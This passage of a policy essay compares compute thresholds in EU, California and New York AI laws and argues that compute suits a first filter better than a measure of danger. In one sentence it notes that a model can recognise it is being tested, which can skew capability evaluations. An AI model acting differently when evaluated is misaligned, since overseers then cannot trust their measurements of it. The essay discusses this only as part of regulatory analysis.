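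The compute count also depends on how training is defined. The EU law includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data, along with the main training run. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, so the duty to notify can apply before the model exists.

European lawmakers also allowed for false alarms and misses. A developer whose model is above the limit can argue that it is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the limit if it is equally capable. Both corrections require judgement, but only in disputed cases.

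California and New York set higher compute thresholds than the European Union, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations crosses the European threshold but neither of theirs. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. It places the most extensive duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

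California's law requires large developers above its compute threshold to publish a framework that describes how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities. Each developer chooses its own capability threshold and how to measure it. According to Williams and Freund, company policies like Anthropic's served as a model for such laws. OpenAI (2026) has since published a separate document explaining how its practices meet the requirements in California and the EU.

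### Measurable, but measuring what?

Compute thresholds have strong measurement advantages. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, when there is no model to test. The model can't lower the figure by recognising that it is being tested, and poor elicitation doesn't change it. An auditor with access to the hardware records should arrive at nearly the same number as the company. Large amounts of compute are also expensive, so a high threshold doesn't affect universities and small firms.

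The weakness of a compute threshold is its assumption that hazard always rises with training compute. More compute has generally produced more capable models when methods stayed the same, but methods improve. Anthropic's illustration of normal progress has algorithms becoming three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need about 3.3 × 10²⁴ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ the year after. If the European limit stayed fixed, it would cover the first model with that capability but miss an equally dangerous one trained two years later.

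A fixed compute threshold can also trigger safeguards unnecessarily. If developers triple their compute each year, a company that trains at 10²⁴ operations today will pass 10²⁵ in a little over two years, and by then its model may be unremarkable. The same threshold would produce more misses among efficient models and more false alarms among ordinary ones. Raising it would reduce the false alarms but increase the misses further.

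Evidence from Anthropic suggests that the link between training compute and capability is already weakening. METR was confident that the company's faster progress since October 2025 didn't come from a faster increase in training compute, and attributed most of it to AI's help with research. The finding covers only one company, whose compute was still growing. Even so, anyone who tracked only whether compute was growing faster would miss the change that most worried METR.

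Training compute also doesn't measure risks added after training, when better tools and more attempts can make a model more dangerous. A developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers and get much of its ability with far less compute. A general compute threshold can also miss dangerous specialised models. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a general reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations but lowered it to 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Its drafters evidently thought that a thousandth of the compute could be enough for concern in that field.

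The European Commission can amend its compute threshold, and a California agency must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether lawmakers should change the state's definitions. An update restores the link between compute and capability only for a while, and choosing the new threshold requires measuring capabilities.

Compute therefore works better as a first filter than as a measure of danger. Regulators can easily use it to decide which developers must run evaluations, then use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. The threshold should err on the low side, like the first stage of the classifier in Claude Code, because an unnecessary evaluation takes some time and money, while a dangerous model below the threshold may never be evaluated. By that reasoning, Europe's 10²⁵ is a better choice than the American 10²⁶, provided that regulators keep the duties for harmless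 models light and use their power to designate dangerous models below the threshold.
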